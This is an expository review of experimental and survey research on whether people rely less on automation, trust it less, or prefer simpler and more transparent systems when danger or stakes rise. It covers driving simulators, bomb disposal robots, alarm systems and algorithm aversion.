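This experiment varied situational risk without separating probability from severity, since a hazardous road can make an accident more likely, worse, or both. It's also unclear whether participants were right to rely less on the automation. A hazard is a reason to distrust the route planner if the driver knows about it and the planner ignores it, as with a flooded bridge, but a reason to follow the planner if it has better information about hazards than the driver does. Lyons and Stokes (2012) found that people doing a military navigation task relied more on an automated tool under high risk, so greater danger on a route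 doesn't always reduce reliance on automation.

*Decision-making at intersections* (Sutton and Vangsness, 2022) asked people to judge whether a car approaching a yellow light should brake. The study varied the objective risk by changing the car's distance from the intersection, and participants imagined driving with and without automated braking. They favoured braking more strongly when they imagined driving without the automation. They also favoured braking more when the car was further away, the opposite of what Sutton and Vangsness had expected. This pattern was similar with and without automation. Participants did not choose whether to use automated braking, so the results show how people think a car should behave but provide little evidence about when they would let automation take over.

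### Costly errors

Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) varied the severity of an error more cleanly, although nobody was in danger. They gave 16 people aged 18 to 28 and 16 people aged 65 to 74 a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. Some trials had a larger penalty for an error, and some had a larger penalty for verifying the aid's answer. Ezer and colleagues classed participants as relying on the aid if they agreed with it without counting by hand.

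Participants relied on the aid less when errors had more serious consequences, which is the direction the checking rule recommends. However, they relied on it too little overall.

Younger adults tended to adjust their behaviour more than older adults as the costs changed. Ezer and colleagues suggest that older adults may have been less able to track the changes, and recommend that designers consider stating the costs explicitly. If this explanation is right, some people may not become more careful in danger because they haven't noticed the stakes have changed, rather than because they don't care.

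Ezer and colleagues report that participants relied on the aid more when verification cost less. This is puzzling because the checking rule implies that people should check more often, and so rely on the aid less, when a check costs less. The response to the cost of errors agrees with the rule, but the experiment as a whole does not clearly show that people weigh the cost of a check against its benefit.

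### More serious decisions

Relying less could be sensible in both the delivery game and the counting task, but it was a mistake in the experiment Filiz and colleagues report in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*. They studied algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to use an algorithm even though it performs better than the human alternative. They framed decisions as having more or less serious consequences, and participants avoided the algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious. This reduced their chance of success in the most important decisions.

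Suppose again that dosing software makes 20 errors per 1,000 patients and doctors make 50. If doctors reject the software for 20 per cent of vitamin C prescriptions, the average is 26 errors per 1,000. If they reject it for 40 per cent of heparin prescriptions because heparin is more dangerous, the average rises to 32, and their attempt to protect patients taking heparin would harm more of them.

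A fall in reliance can therefore have opposite effects on safety in different experiments. Participants who avoided unreliable delivery vehicles protected bystanders, because manual delivery was safe, while those who avoided the better algorithm made failure more likely. If a researcher reports only that people used automation less when the stakes were higher, readers cannot tell whether safety improved or worsened.

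People don't always see automation as riskier than a human when the consequences are serious. Klein, Depping and colleagues (2023), in *Application of artificial intelligence*, describe a Dutch study by Araujo and colleagues (2020), who asked people to rate the risk of decisions in media, health and justice. People rated an AI's decision as less risky than a human expert's when the impact was high, and saw no difference when it was low.

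This is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms in serious cases, but the two studies measured different things. Araujo and colleagues measured perceived risk and did not ask people to choose between the AI and the expert. A person could think that an AI judge is less likely than a human judge to make a biased decision and still want a human to decide their own case.

### When manual work is dangerous

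Yagoda's dissertation on robots opens with Timothy Johns, a US Navy bomb disposal technician in Baquba, Iraq. He entered a house to look for a suspected bomb and found two pipe bombs under the stairs, which exploded as he turned to leave. Johns had not sent in a robot, because people had already been walking around the area and the robot was unreliable inside buildings.

Bomb disposal robots let people work from a safe distance. The more likely a bomb is to explode, the more dangerous it is to go in person, and the stronger the case for sending a robot that can do the job. The delivery game was the reverse, because the person who chose manual work avoided all danger.

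Yagoda (2013), in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?*, asked 329 people to rate six real ground robots for bomb disposal, surveillance and rescue tasks. Each robot was paired with six tasks, three of which suited its capabilities. Participants saw a profile of each robot with a photograph, the manufacturer's specifications, invented ratings from past operators and the level of operational risk. Some participants saw high risk for every robot and others saw low risk. All participants rated how effective, useful and easy to use the robot would be for each task, and how strongly they agreed that they would use it if the choice were theirs. Yagoda combined these ratings into a score for the likelihood of using the robot.

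Higher risk reduced the average score for tasks that suited the robot from 319 to 306, a 4 per cent drop small enough that its statistical significance depended on the analysis. For tasks that did not suit the robot, the score fell significantly, from 251 to 224, or 11 per cent. So when the risk was high, people became pickier mainly about unsuitable robots, which is sensible.

For suitable tasks, good ratings from past operators raised the score from 286 to 335, an effect nearly four times that of risk. When the ratings were good, higher risk made no significant difference, even for unsuitable tasks. Yagoda warns that high trust could therefore lead someone to send a robot on a dangerous mission it cannot complete.

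The risk levels in the profiles came from a US Department of Defense standard that grades a mishap by both how often it is likely to happen and how much harm it would do. In a preliminary experiment, 50 people used these grades to classify 36 tasks. They classified disabling an improvised bomb in a crowded, hostile place as the most dangerous and lifting small rocks off a person as among the least. Under the standard, a frequent mishap with critical effects ranks just above an occasional one with catastrophic effects. A high grade can therefore reflect either a high probability or a severe outcome, and the main experiment cannot show which of them affected its ratings.

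It is also unclear whether participants thought the grade described the robot or the mission. Because it appeared in the robot's profile, some may have thought the robot itself was dangerous to use. That would be relational risk, and a lower score would be unsurprising. If they thought it described the mission, a lower score is harder to justify, at least for a robot that suits the task. Participants also rated the robots from home, and they might choose differently with a bomb in the next room.

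### Trust and stated preferences

People in danger might rely less on automation because they trust it less, or because they want to be more careful with a system they trust just as much. Studies of trust alone have had mixed results. Satterfield's *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* compared trust in an autonomous teammate under low and high risk, then tested whether experience with automation changed the effect of risk. Participants trusted automation less after seeing it fail in training, but the evidence that higher risk lowered their trust was mixed.

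*Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems* (Nare and Jurewicz, 2024) describes a simulated emergency department in which people rated their trust in an automated tool that classified patients' cardiac risk. They trusted it more when the patient's risk was more severe. One possible reason is that people worry less about a high-risk result than a low-risk one, since a false alarm may lead only to unnecessary tests. If so, they were responding to the consequences of a particular kind of error, and not just to how ill the patient was. But participants only rated their trust, so the study doesn't show that they would have let the tool decide their treatment.

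Stuck and Tomlinson describe the research on risk and trust in automation as limited, but conclude that the presence of risk and people's perception of situational risk both affect what they do with automation. The effect could be more reliance or less, and the experiments on route planning and military navigation suggest that both occur.

Surveys can cover many more tasks than an experiment, though they usually ask what people would prefer. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) collected opinions on 100 tasks and compared four possible influences on delegation: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Trust correlated most strongly with how much of a task people wanted AI to do. Respondents seldom wanted AI to have full control, and strongly preferred that a human lead and the machine help.

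Danger may still matter even though the correlation with trust is stronger. People asked how much they trust AI to perform surgery may already be considering the consequences of a mistake, so their answers would partly measure perceived risk. Tasks that differ in risk also tend to differ in other ways. Surgery is more dangerous than sorting photographs, but it is also harder, less familiar to most respondents and more closely associated with a human professional. A survey cannot vary the danger of surgery without changing anything else about it.

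A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), also found a strong association with trust. It asked about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as give advice. Respondents with higher trust in AI had about three times the odds of choosing a higher level of automation, and those who had already used AI for the same task had about 1.4 times the odds. Respondents also preferred more automation when they expected it to save them money. Their general attitude towards AI made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors. The results suggest that people who are used to delegating a task to AI may be more willing to delegate it than newcomers facing the same danger. But the survey compared different people and tasks, so it doesn't show how reliance would change if the same task became more dangerous.

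People in danger may also want to keep using automation but check its work. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) cites Loft and colleagues (2023) for the finding that people prefer to evaluate AI outputs when the risk is high. An experiment that only lets people use or reject automation cannot detect this preference. In the delivery game, participants could either send the automated vehicle alone or deliver manually. If a participant chose manual delivery but would have sent the vehicle with a colleague walking beside it, the game still recorded a refusal to rely on automation.

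## What makes people hold back from automation in danger?

A driver who takes back the wheel in heavy rain may have lost trust in the car. But a driver who still trusts the car may want a larger margin of safety, want to be in control when something could go wrong, or refuse to let a machine decide whether somebody else gets hurt. Showing drivers the car's record might help if danger has lowered their trust in a car that drives well, but it would do little for those who already trust the car and want to steer anyway.

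### Drivers in the rain

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured both trust and reliance. Forty drivers with little or no experience of automated driving used a motorway simulator in which the car steered and kept its speed by itself. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the automation was on, but they remained responsible for safety and could switch it off at any time.

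Each driver covered the same 33 km three times, in about 15 minutes per drive. The first drive was in sunshine and the automation worked reliably. In the second, high-risk drive, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Ebinger and colleagues also told the drivers that half of their pay depended on how well they drove, although everyone received the full amount.

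The drivers rated their current trust in the system eight times per drive, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Eye-tracking glasses recorded whether they were looking at the video or the driving, and the simulator counted how often they switched the automation off.

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Published effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
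| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42.5% | 27.4% | 0.72 |

All three differences were statistically significant. An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much people vary, and by a common convention 0.8 or more is large. Ebinger and colleagues describe their effect sizes as the average change divided by how much the change varies between drivers. But their test statistics imply that this calculation would give 1.64, 0.85 and 1.00, so the published figures seem to use the spread of scores within each drive instead. The changes are substantial on either calculation. The tests of takeovers and monitoring covered only 34 and 33 of the 40 drivers.

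Trust and reliance fell together, as we would expect if danger lowers trust and lower trust makes people more careful. However, Ebinger and colleagues did not test whether the drivers whose trust fell most also took over most often, so danger could have lowered trust and increased takeovers separately.

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The extra monitoring is consistent with the checking rule. But taking over is appropriate only if the driver handles heavy rain better than the car does, and the paper reports no comparison of the two.

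### Rain, swerves and money

The high-risk drive changed several things at once, and the swerves are the hardest to interpret. Rain makes the situation more dangerous, but a car that drifts towards the next lane also gives its driver a reason to think it steers badly, which might reduce trust even on a dry road.

The third drive shows that bad steering can lower trust without rain or money at stake. Twice during this drive, the car swerved right into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half of the drivers and near the end for the others. Trust fell by 31 per cent on average after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the early group, trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended. Drivers were clearly judging the car by how it had just behaved. However, these swerves were much worse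 than the ones in the rain, so they do not show how much the slight swerves in the rain lowered trust.

The money could have affected takeovers directly. Drivers who expected to lose pay for poor driving, and who thought they could drive more smoothly than the car, had a reason to take over even if they weren't worried about a crash.

The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their result, because people usually trust and use automation more as they get used to it. That is a fair point about familiarity, but by the second drive, drivers may also have been tired, bored, or more confident about switching the automation off. More seriously, Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation, so a driver could reasonably have concluded that the second version was worse.

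*How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes another simulator experiment, in which the researchers varied visibility and the automation's reliability independently for 37 drivers. Low reliability reduced trust, but low visibility did not significantly affect it.

*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same experiment at an earlier stage. Drivers looked for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen while the car drove itself and warned them of stopped vehicles. The warnings were either always right or false 30 per cent of the time, and drivers could see either 1,000 or 500 feet ahead, depending on the fog. Every driver experienced all four combinations, in an order that varied between drivers, which avoids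 the problem of one condition always coming second.

These results suggest that in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the swerves lowered trust more than the rain did. But the fog may not have been very frightening. At 500 feet a driver had seven seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle, the car would brake by itself before hitting it, and a driver who failed to steer around it lost 25 points. Heavy rain might have lowered trust more, especially with half the driver's pay at stake.

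Drivers who trusted the car more tended to watch the road less, but Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that this relationship was weaker in fog. Perhaps even a trusting driver wants to watch the road in fog. If so, danger would affect reliance without affecting trust. This also seems to have happened in the virtual-reality experiment at a simulated height, where checking changed but trust did not.

### Higher stakes without lower trust

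In a flight-simulator experiment, higher stakes even seemed to raise trust. Forty people used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched four engine gauges. An alarm helped them with the gauges, but 30 per cent of its warnings were false. The experimenters told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed badly. The threat was empty, but this group still rated the risk higher, at an average of 44 out of 60 compared with 30 in the other group.

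When the target in the joystick task needed more correction, the group with more to lose trusted the alarm's performance more (48.5 against 42.8). When the target needed less correction, the groups' trust scores were similar (45.2 and 46.3). The data were 4.6 times as likely if the effect of the threat depended on how much correction the target needed as if it did not, which is modest evidence. The threat had no clear effect on trust overall, where people looked or how well they performed. Participants also didn't find the task more demanding when the target needed more correction, although that version was meant to be harder. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that danger increases trust, and it gives no indication that danger reduces it.

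The results may differ from those of the drive in the rain because Ebinger and colleagues' car drove worse when the danger was greater. The alarm was equally reliable for both groups, and drivers in the fog experiment met both reliable and unreliable warnings at each level of visibility. People may lower their trust mainly when they see automation perform badly, and danger by itself may have little effect.

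Satterfield's mixed results on risk and trust are harder to interpret. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment from the same university that appears to be the first of Satterfield's two. Thirty people received $50 each and defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation. One group stood to lose $10 if they scored below a set mark, and the other group stood to lose $40. Each participant controlled four drones in one area, while an autonomous teammate controlled four in another.

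Participants could also destroy enemies in the teammate's area, but the scoring made this worthwhile only if the teammate was fairly unreliable. For the more valuable kind of enemy, participants earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed it and 30 if they destroyed it themselves, and lost 30 if it got through. If *p* is the chance that the teammate misses, leaving the enemy to the teammate earns an average of 50(1 − *p*) − 30*p* points. A participant who was certain to hit the enemy would therefore gain by intervening only if *p* was above 25 per cent. The threshold was the same for the other kind of enemy, because all the points were halved.

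The group with $40 to lose intervened more than the group with $10 to lose. They let fewer enemies through, but they did not score significantly higher. Shaw suggests that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and give themselves unnecessary work.

Shaw treats an intervention as a sign of low trust, but people may have intervened for other reasons. A participant with $40 at stake may have trusted the teammate just as much but tried harder. Driving researchers face the same difficulty with braking. He, Stapel and colleagues, in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation reacting to merging and braking vehicles* (2022), found that braking was a good indicator of both high perceived risk and low trust, so researchers cannot tell from braking alone which of the two made a driver brake.

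### When trust affects what people do

Danger could also make trust affect people's decisions more without lowering it. When nothing is at stake, a person may respond to an alarm out of habit or curiosity, however much they trust it, but when a mistake would have serious consequences, they may start to consider whether to trust the alarm before responding.

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested this idea with 88 people who did a simulated flight task while responding to an alarm system. Half were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. Each person used one system that was 90 per cent reliable and another that was 60 per cent reliable. For some people the systems' errors were mostly false alarms, and for others they were mostly misses, meaning that the alarm stayed silent when something was wrong.

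Research on alarms divides reliance in the broad sense into "compliance", which is acting when the alarm sounds, and a narrower kind of "reliance", which is taking no action while the alarm is silent. More false alarms made people comply less but did not change what they did during silence, while more misses affected what they did during silence but not their compliance.

Chancey and Handley used mediation analysis to find out whether trust explained these effects. This method estimates how much of a cause's effect might come through an intermediate factor. In an invented example, switching to an alarm with more false alarms reduces compliance by 20 percentage points and lowers trust by 10 points on a questionnaire. Among people using equally reliable alarms, each point of lower trust goes with half a percentage point less compliance. Trust would then account for 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points,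 a quarter of the effect, and something else would account for the rest.

The calculation shows whether the data fit such a chain. If false alarms did not lower trust, or if people with lower trust complied just as often, the data would count against the explanation. But a good fit does not prove that lower trust made people comply less, because researchers can control how often an alarm is wrong but only measure how much each person trusts it. A generally sceptical person may both give low trust ratings and ignore alarms. People may also notice that they have been ignoring an alarm and conclude that they don't trust it.

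False alarms appeared to affect compliance through trust, but the evidence suggested that misses did not affect behaviour during silence in the same way. Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), which describes an experiment with the same design, explains why trust might matter only in the first case. An alarm that sounds gives the operator an obvious choice between responding and carrying on, whereas silence does not, so an operator may never consider whether to trust it.

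Chancey and Handley examined separate components of trust and found that false alarms affected behaviour through them only in the high-risk group. False alarms affected compliance through "purpose", which concerns why the designers built the system. They affected what people did during silence through "process", which concerns how the system works, although they had no overall effect on that behaviour. This suggests that people act on their trust when they have something to lose. It is weaker evidence that they do so because of the danger, since an effect that is equally strong in two groups of 44 can reach statistical significance in one and narrowly miss it in the other.

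In the fog experiment, by contrast, trust predicted monitoring less well when visibility was poor. The two findings may be compatible. Trust can determine whether someone believes an alarm, but a driver in fog has a reason to watch the road however much they trust the car. Danger might therefore strengthen the influence of trust on some behaviours and weaken it on others.

Chancey and Handley's analysis also started from the alarm's errors. It shows how people may respond to a faulty alarm when something is at stake, but not whether danger lowers trust in an alarm that works well.

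### A weaker sense of control

Trust may therefore explain only part of why people hold back. The evidence for the other explanations comes from studies in which participants faced no threat of injury to themselves, not even a simulated one, so applying it to a driver in heavy rain is an extrapolation.

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their outcomes. Automation can weaken it because the person causes the outcome less directly. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, suggest that a weaker sense of agency makes people more cautious. They tested this with the balloon task, a standard measure of risk-taking in which each pump of an on-screen balloon earns a small amount of money, but a burst balloon earns nothing.

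In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for every pump or started the inflation and let the computer pump every 0.3 seconds. They could stop at any time. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps when they did the pumping and 14.8 when the computer did. This agrees with the agency explanation, but automatic inflation is also harder to stop at the right moment, so a student who wanted to stop at 17 might have pressed the key early to be safe.

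The second experiment avoided this problem by having the computer do all the pumping after the start. Chen and Zhang varied how much control 43 students had over starting it. At one extreme, students chose when to start and which key to press, and at the other, the balloon started by itself. Their average feeling of control was 5.1 out of 7 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Students allowed 21.7 pumps when the computer chose only the key, 21.2 when it chose the key and the timing, and 20.5 when the balloon started by itself. These differences are small, and the version in which students chose both the key and the timing did not differ significantly from the others.

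Chen and Zhang attributed the whole effect to the sense of agency, based on a mediation analysis. But the students rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew the outcome. A long, profitable round may have made them feel in control, which would reverse the supposed order of cause and effect. The analysis also pooled balloons from all the students. If students who pump more also tend to feel more in control, pooling can make the two look connected even if changing one doesn't affect the other.

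A third experiment added a warning that appeared when the balloon was about half full. Students took more risk when the warning was more reliable: they allowed 32.5 pumps when it appeared for 20 per cent of balloons and 37.4 when it appeared for 80 per cent. They also felt more in control, but in Chen and Zhang's analysis this sense of agency accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. The rest is easily explained, because a student who sees the warning knows that the balloon can take roughly as many pumps again, so allowing more pumps is sensible whether or not the student feels in control.

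The experiments measured how cautiously these students behaved when a computer was already doing part of the work. None of them chose whether to use automation, so their behavior resembles that of a driver who brakes early more than that of one who refuses to switch the automation on. The stakes were also tiny, at a hundredth of a yuan per pump in the first experiment.

Applying this to real danger requires a further assumption, that feeling in control makes people underestimate risk. Chen and Zhang cite research by Horswill and McKenna (1999) in which people who feel strongly in control tend to underestimate risk. In terms of the reliance inequality, a driver who feels safe at the wheel underestimates *m*, the chance of a death when driving by hand. If the driver judges the risk of automated driving more accurately, it may look more dangerous than manual driving even when it is safer, and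 this apparent difference matters more as the loss from a crash grows. This would explain why people take over in danger even when their trust in the automation has not fallen. Researchers could test this by varying how much control people feel, keeping the automation's reliability and the danger the same, and letting people choose whether to use the automation.

### Responsibility for harm to others

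People may also avoid automation because they feel responsible for whoever might get hurt. *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018) examined whether people would let a machine do a task that affected a third party. Participants were reluctant, and impartial observers were fairly critical of those who delegated. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the reluctance. This is direct evidence that people can hold back for reasons other than a lack of trust, but the third party could only lose money.

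Gogoll and Uhl describe the reluctance as an aversion to machines themselves, but this doesn't explain why people feel it. If people feared blame for delegating, they would avoid machines most when others could punish them. But in *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that people who delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who delegated to another person. Feier and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier experiment could not determine exactly what caused the aversion.

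A wish to avoid responsibility can even increase reliance on automation. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people could make a real decision about a donation themselves or delegate it, and they were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. Some also seemed to adjust their beliefs about the AI's ability in ways that justified delegating to it. A doctor who fears blame for a wrong dose might likewise follow the software to have a defence if the patient dies.

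In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies showing that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This dislike may come from the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, since mediation analyses linked the two. Bigman and Gray also examined whether people would accept machines more readily if the machines only gave advice, or seemed more capable of feeling or more expert.

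Decisions in driving, medicine and war can involve death, so these studies are more relevant to physical danger than the financial experiments. But participants judged whether machines should make such decisions, and nobody's safety depended on their answers. A person might object to a machine deciding who gets a transplant and still follow its advice about a heparin dose.

The explanation also fits some dangers better than others. Participants in Liehner and colleagues' delivery game may have felt responsible for the bystanders, but they had a simpler reason to avoid unreliable vehicles, since manual delivery was safe. A driver alone on a mountain road mainly endangers themselves, so blame for harming somebody else is hardly a concern. If responsibility is important, people should rely on automation less when its failure would hurt a stranger than when it would cause the same injury to themselves.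 An experiment could compare these cases with the same error rates and severity of harm.

### How people weigh large and small errors

People may also hold back from automation because of the kinds of mistakes they are willing to accept. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feels larger than an equal difference between two bad forecasts. This can make people prefer a method that is sometimes exactly right, even if it is worse on average. In their nine studies, people were less willing to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict.

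Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always wrong by 3 units, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and wrong by 8 units the other half. The algorithm's average error is 3 and the human's is 4. But if a person's displeasure at an error equals the square root of its size, their average displeasure is about 1.7 with the algorithm and 1.4 with the human, so they will choose the human.

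This theory is about unpredictability, so it needs an extra assumption to predict an effect of danger. If the stakes double, both figures double and the human keeps the same proportional lead. However, automation usually has other benefits, such as saving time. A doctor may use software for vitamin C because the time saved outweighs a slight preference for human judgement, but not for heparin, where any difference in accuracy seems more important. The doctor's opinion of the software would be the same in both cases, but if it were mistaken, the mistake would matter more when there was danger. This could help to explain why participants in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* avoided a better algorithm more often when the consequences were serious.

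Dietvorst and Bharti suggest that their findings may extend to medical decisions, but they did not test people under a threat of physical harm. The extension is doubtful for tasks where harm grows faster than the error. For example, a slightly high dose of heparin may do nothing, but a far larger one can kill. If harm grows with the square of the error, the algorithm in the example scores 9 and the human 32, which makes the human more than three times as dangerous. Preferring the human would then be a serious mistake. But people who know that a large error could kill might stop treating it as only a little worse than a moderate one, in which case greater danger would make them more willing to use the algorithm.

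## Do people prefer simple automation when the stakes are high?

A doctor who is uneasy about dosing software may be able to use a simpler program instead of working by hand. The doctor might prefer the simpler program when a patient could die, but that may depend on whether it is simpler because it does less of the task, is easier to understand or has fewer functions.

The clearest sign that people prefer simple automation when the stakes are high would be if they chose the simpler of two equally accurate aids more often as danger rose. Researchers have mostly measured other things, such as how much people check an aid, how much they trust it, or how important they think it is to understand it. These measures can disagree. A person might trust the simpler aid more and still check it less, or say that understanding an aid is important and then follow one they don't understand.

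### Automation that does less of the task

Researchers in Berlin compared information automation with decision automation in virtual reality. Participants played an operator who repairs a transmitter mast on another planet. A capsule took them to each fault, which they fixed by hand. To reach the mast, they walked across the laboratory, which looked like a ramp through the headset. Six of the planet's seven atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp unless the participant first coated it with the right alloy. With the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who didn't get back to the capsule in time fell for a second and a half before the picture turned white.

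The ramp was half a metre above the ground in half of the trials and 70 metres up in the others. The height changed how bad a fall would be, but not how likely the automation was to be wrong.

Participants could look up four readings to identify the atmospheric condition: temperature, acidity, electricity and radiation. The information automation reported whether something was wrong and whether the cause was chemical or energetic, which narrowed the six harmful conditions to three. Its users then needed two readings to diagnose the condition, and had to work out the coating themselves. The decision automation named the condition and the liquids to mix. Its users could act on this immediately or look up the same two readings to confirm it. When either aid reported no problem, users needed all four readings to be certain.

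Both aids were always right, but participants didn't know this. The researchers told them that the system was very reliable and that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis. The analysis covered 65 people, 31 using the information automation and 34 using the decision automation. Each person did 32 trials, in blocks of four that alternated between the two heights.

The researchers measured checking as the share of the necessary readings that people looked up. Users of the information automation looked up about the same share at both heights throughout the experiment. Users of the decision automation looked up fewer readings overall, but more at 70 metres than at half a metre. They also checked less as the experiment went on, though this decline was much smaller at 70 metres.

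The groups responded differently to height, though the difference was only just statistically significant (F(1,63) = 4.17, p ≈ 0.045). The gap in checking between the groups shrank from 0.94 standard deviations at the low height to 0.69 at the high one. In effect, some people in danger used the decision automation more like information automation, treating its diagnosis as a suggestion and checking the readings themselves.

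The researchers excluded three people who never checked the automation at either height. Including them would probably have weakened the result, because danger made no difference to their checking. Decision times showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

Early in the experiment, people using information automation, the simpler aid, trusted it more than people using decision automation trusted theirs. The researchers suggest that this was because everyone had just learned to make the diagnosis without help. Decision automation may have seemed like a machine that had taken over their job and needed supervision, while information automation may have seemed like a useful tool. By the end, trust was about equally high in both groups. Height had no significant effect on trust, and the early difference between the groups was no clearer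 at 70 metres than at half a metre. If danger made people favour simple automation, we might expect that difference to grow with height.

People initially trusted the decision automation less, but they performed better with it. They made more correct diagnoses, finished each trial 13 to 15 seconds faster, and did slightly better at a second task, in which they had to respond when a voice called their number.

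These results don't show which aid people in danger would prefer, because each participant had only one aid and could not switch. Both aids were always right, so participants never learned how either would fail or how easily they could catch its errors. The simpler aid also left little room to skip checks, since a user who looked up no readings would have had to guess among three conditions. Even if danger made both groups equally cautious, only people who had been skipping checks could have checked more.

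In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues compared trust in the two kinds of automation across everyday technologies. They gave 16 short stories to 146 people, who were students, cadets at the US Military Academy, or adults with an average age of about 70. In each story, someone used an automated product that either worked or failed. Some products only provided information, such as a blood glucose meter, while others made decisions or acted on them, such as an insulin pump. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in the story should trust the technology.

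On average, participants rated their trust in information automation at 5.1 and in decision automation at 4.3, but only the cadets showed this gap, with ratings of 5.8 and 3.5. Students (4.5 and 4.6) and older adults (5.0 and 5.1) trusted the two about equally. The cadets' gap was widest for health products, at 6.2 against 2.7, and they trusted decision automation less in health than in banking, transport or consumer electronics. Pak and colleagues had classed health and transport as more severe because a failure there could injure or kill. The cadets' ratings for health fit the idea that people prefer to make decisions themselves when lives are at risk.

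The other ratings fit this explanation less well. Older adults rated transport automation 6.3 whether it informed the driver or acted by itself, although a car that brakes wrongly can kill people. They rated the two kinds differently only in banking, where they preferred decision automation. Students trusted transport about as much as consumer electronics, and health about as little as banking, so their trust did not follow severity either.

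The study also used only one story for each combination of area, type of automation and outcome, so the products differed in more than their degree of automation. For example, an insulin pump acts on the body while a glucose meter only measures blood sugar, and the cadets may have objected to the physical intervention. They also rated products that failed no lower than products that worked, so it is doubtful that their ratings would predict which products they would use. People may also use automation they distrust when they have no manual alternative, as with a pacemaker.

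### Automation that people can understand

People say that understanding an AI matters more when the stakes are higher. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. An AI is interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. The researchers mostly described such an AI to participants as "explainable", meaning that somebody could explain its decisions in non-technical terms.

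In one study, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that gave a recommendation and AI that made the decision. Wanting to understand automation therefore seems to be separate from wanting it to do less.

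Studies of representative samples in the United States and Britain gave similar results, with people rating the importance of explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. But parole and photographs differ in many ways besides their stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues asked 84 people about high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same five uses, including allocating vaccines and reviewing insurance claims. Participants again rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also rated it as more important when the AI was allocating something scarce.

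These questions come close to the right comparison because they varied the stakes and asked people to suppose that the AI was accurate. However, people can rate explainability and accuracy as equally important without having to choose between them. Two further studies asked people to trade one for the other on a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate.

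On average, people leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. Higher stakes made them lean very slightly further, by 0.12 standard deviations among 112 people who saw both levels of stakes, which made the contrast more obvious, and by 0.06 among 1,344 people who each saw only one.

Higher stakes made people care more about understanding AI, but also made them slightly more willing to give up understanding for accuracy. These results are compatible, because people have reason to want both understanding and accuracy when a mistake could ruin someone's life. The slider also made accuracy easy to prefer, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless for allocating vaccines, however well people understand it. Someone who chose accuracy on the slider might still accept one extra error in a thousand for an AI they could understand.

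### Choosing between accuracy and transparency

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to imagine choosing one of three systems for an organisation in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. System A was 75 per cent accurate and fully transparent, B was 85 per cent accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95 per cent accurate and not transparent.

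People choosing a system for medicine leaned more towards accuracy than people choosing for the other three fields. Their odds of choosing a system nearer the accurate end were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high. Based on the regression that Hunsicker and colleagues published, an estimated 41 per cent of people who saw the systems' error rates and did not have to justify their choice would choose the most accurate system for medicine, compared with 27 per cent for hiring. An estimated 26 per cent would choose the fully transparent system for medicine, compared with 39 per cent for hiring.

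Hunsicker and colleagues chose four fields that all count as high-risk under European law. They did not vary the danger, so their results don't show that danger makes people give up simplicity. The medical system predicted a disease of the retina, which can damage a person's sight but doesn't kill, while the one for criminal justice helped decide which offenders would get a place in a rehabilitation programme. One explanation Hunsicker and colleagues suggest is that people cared less about transparency in medicine because they didn't expect to understand a diagnosis anyway.

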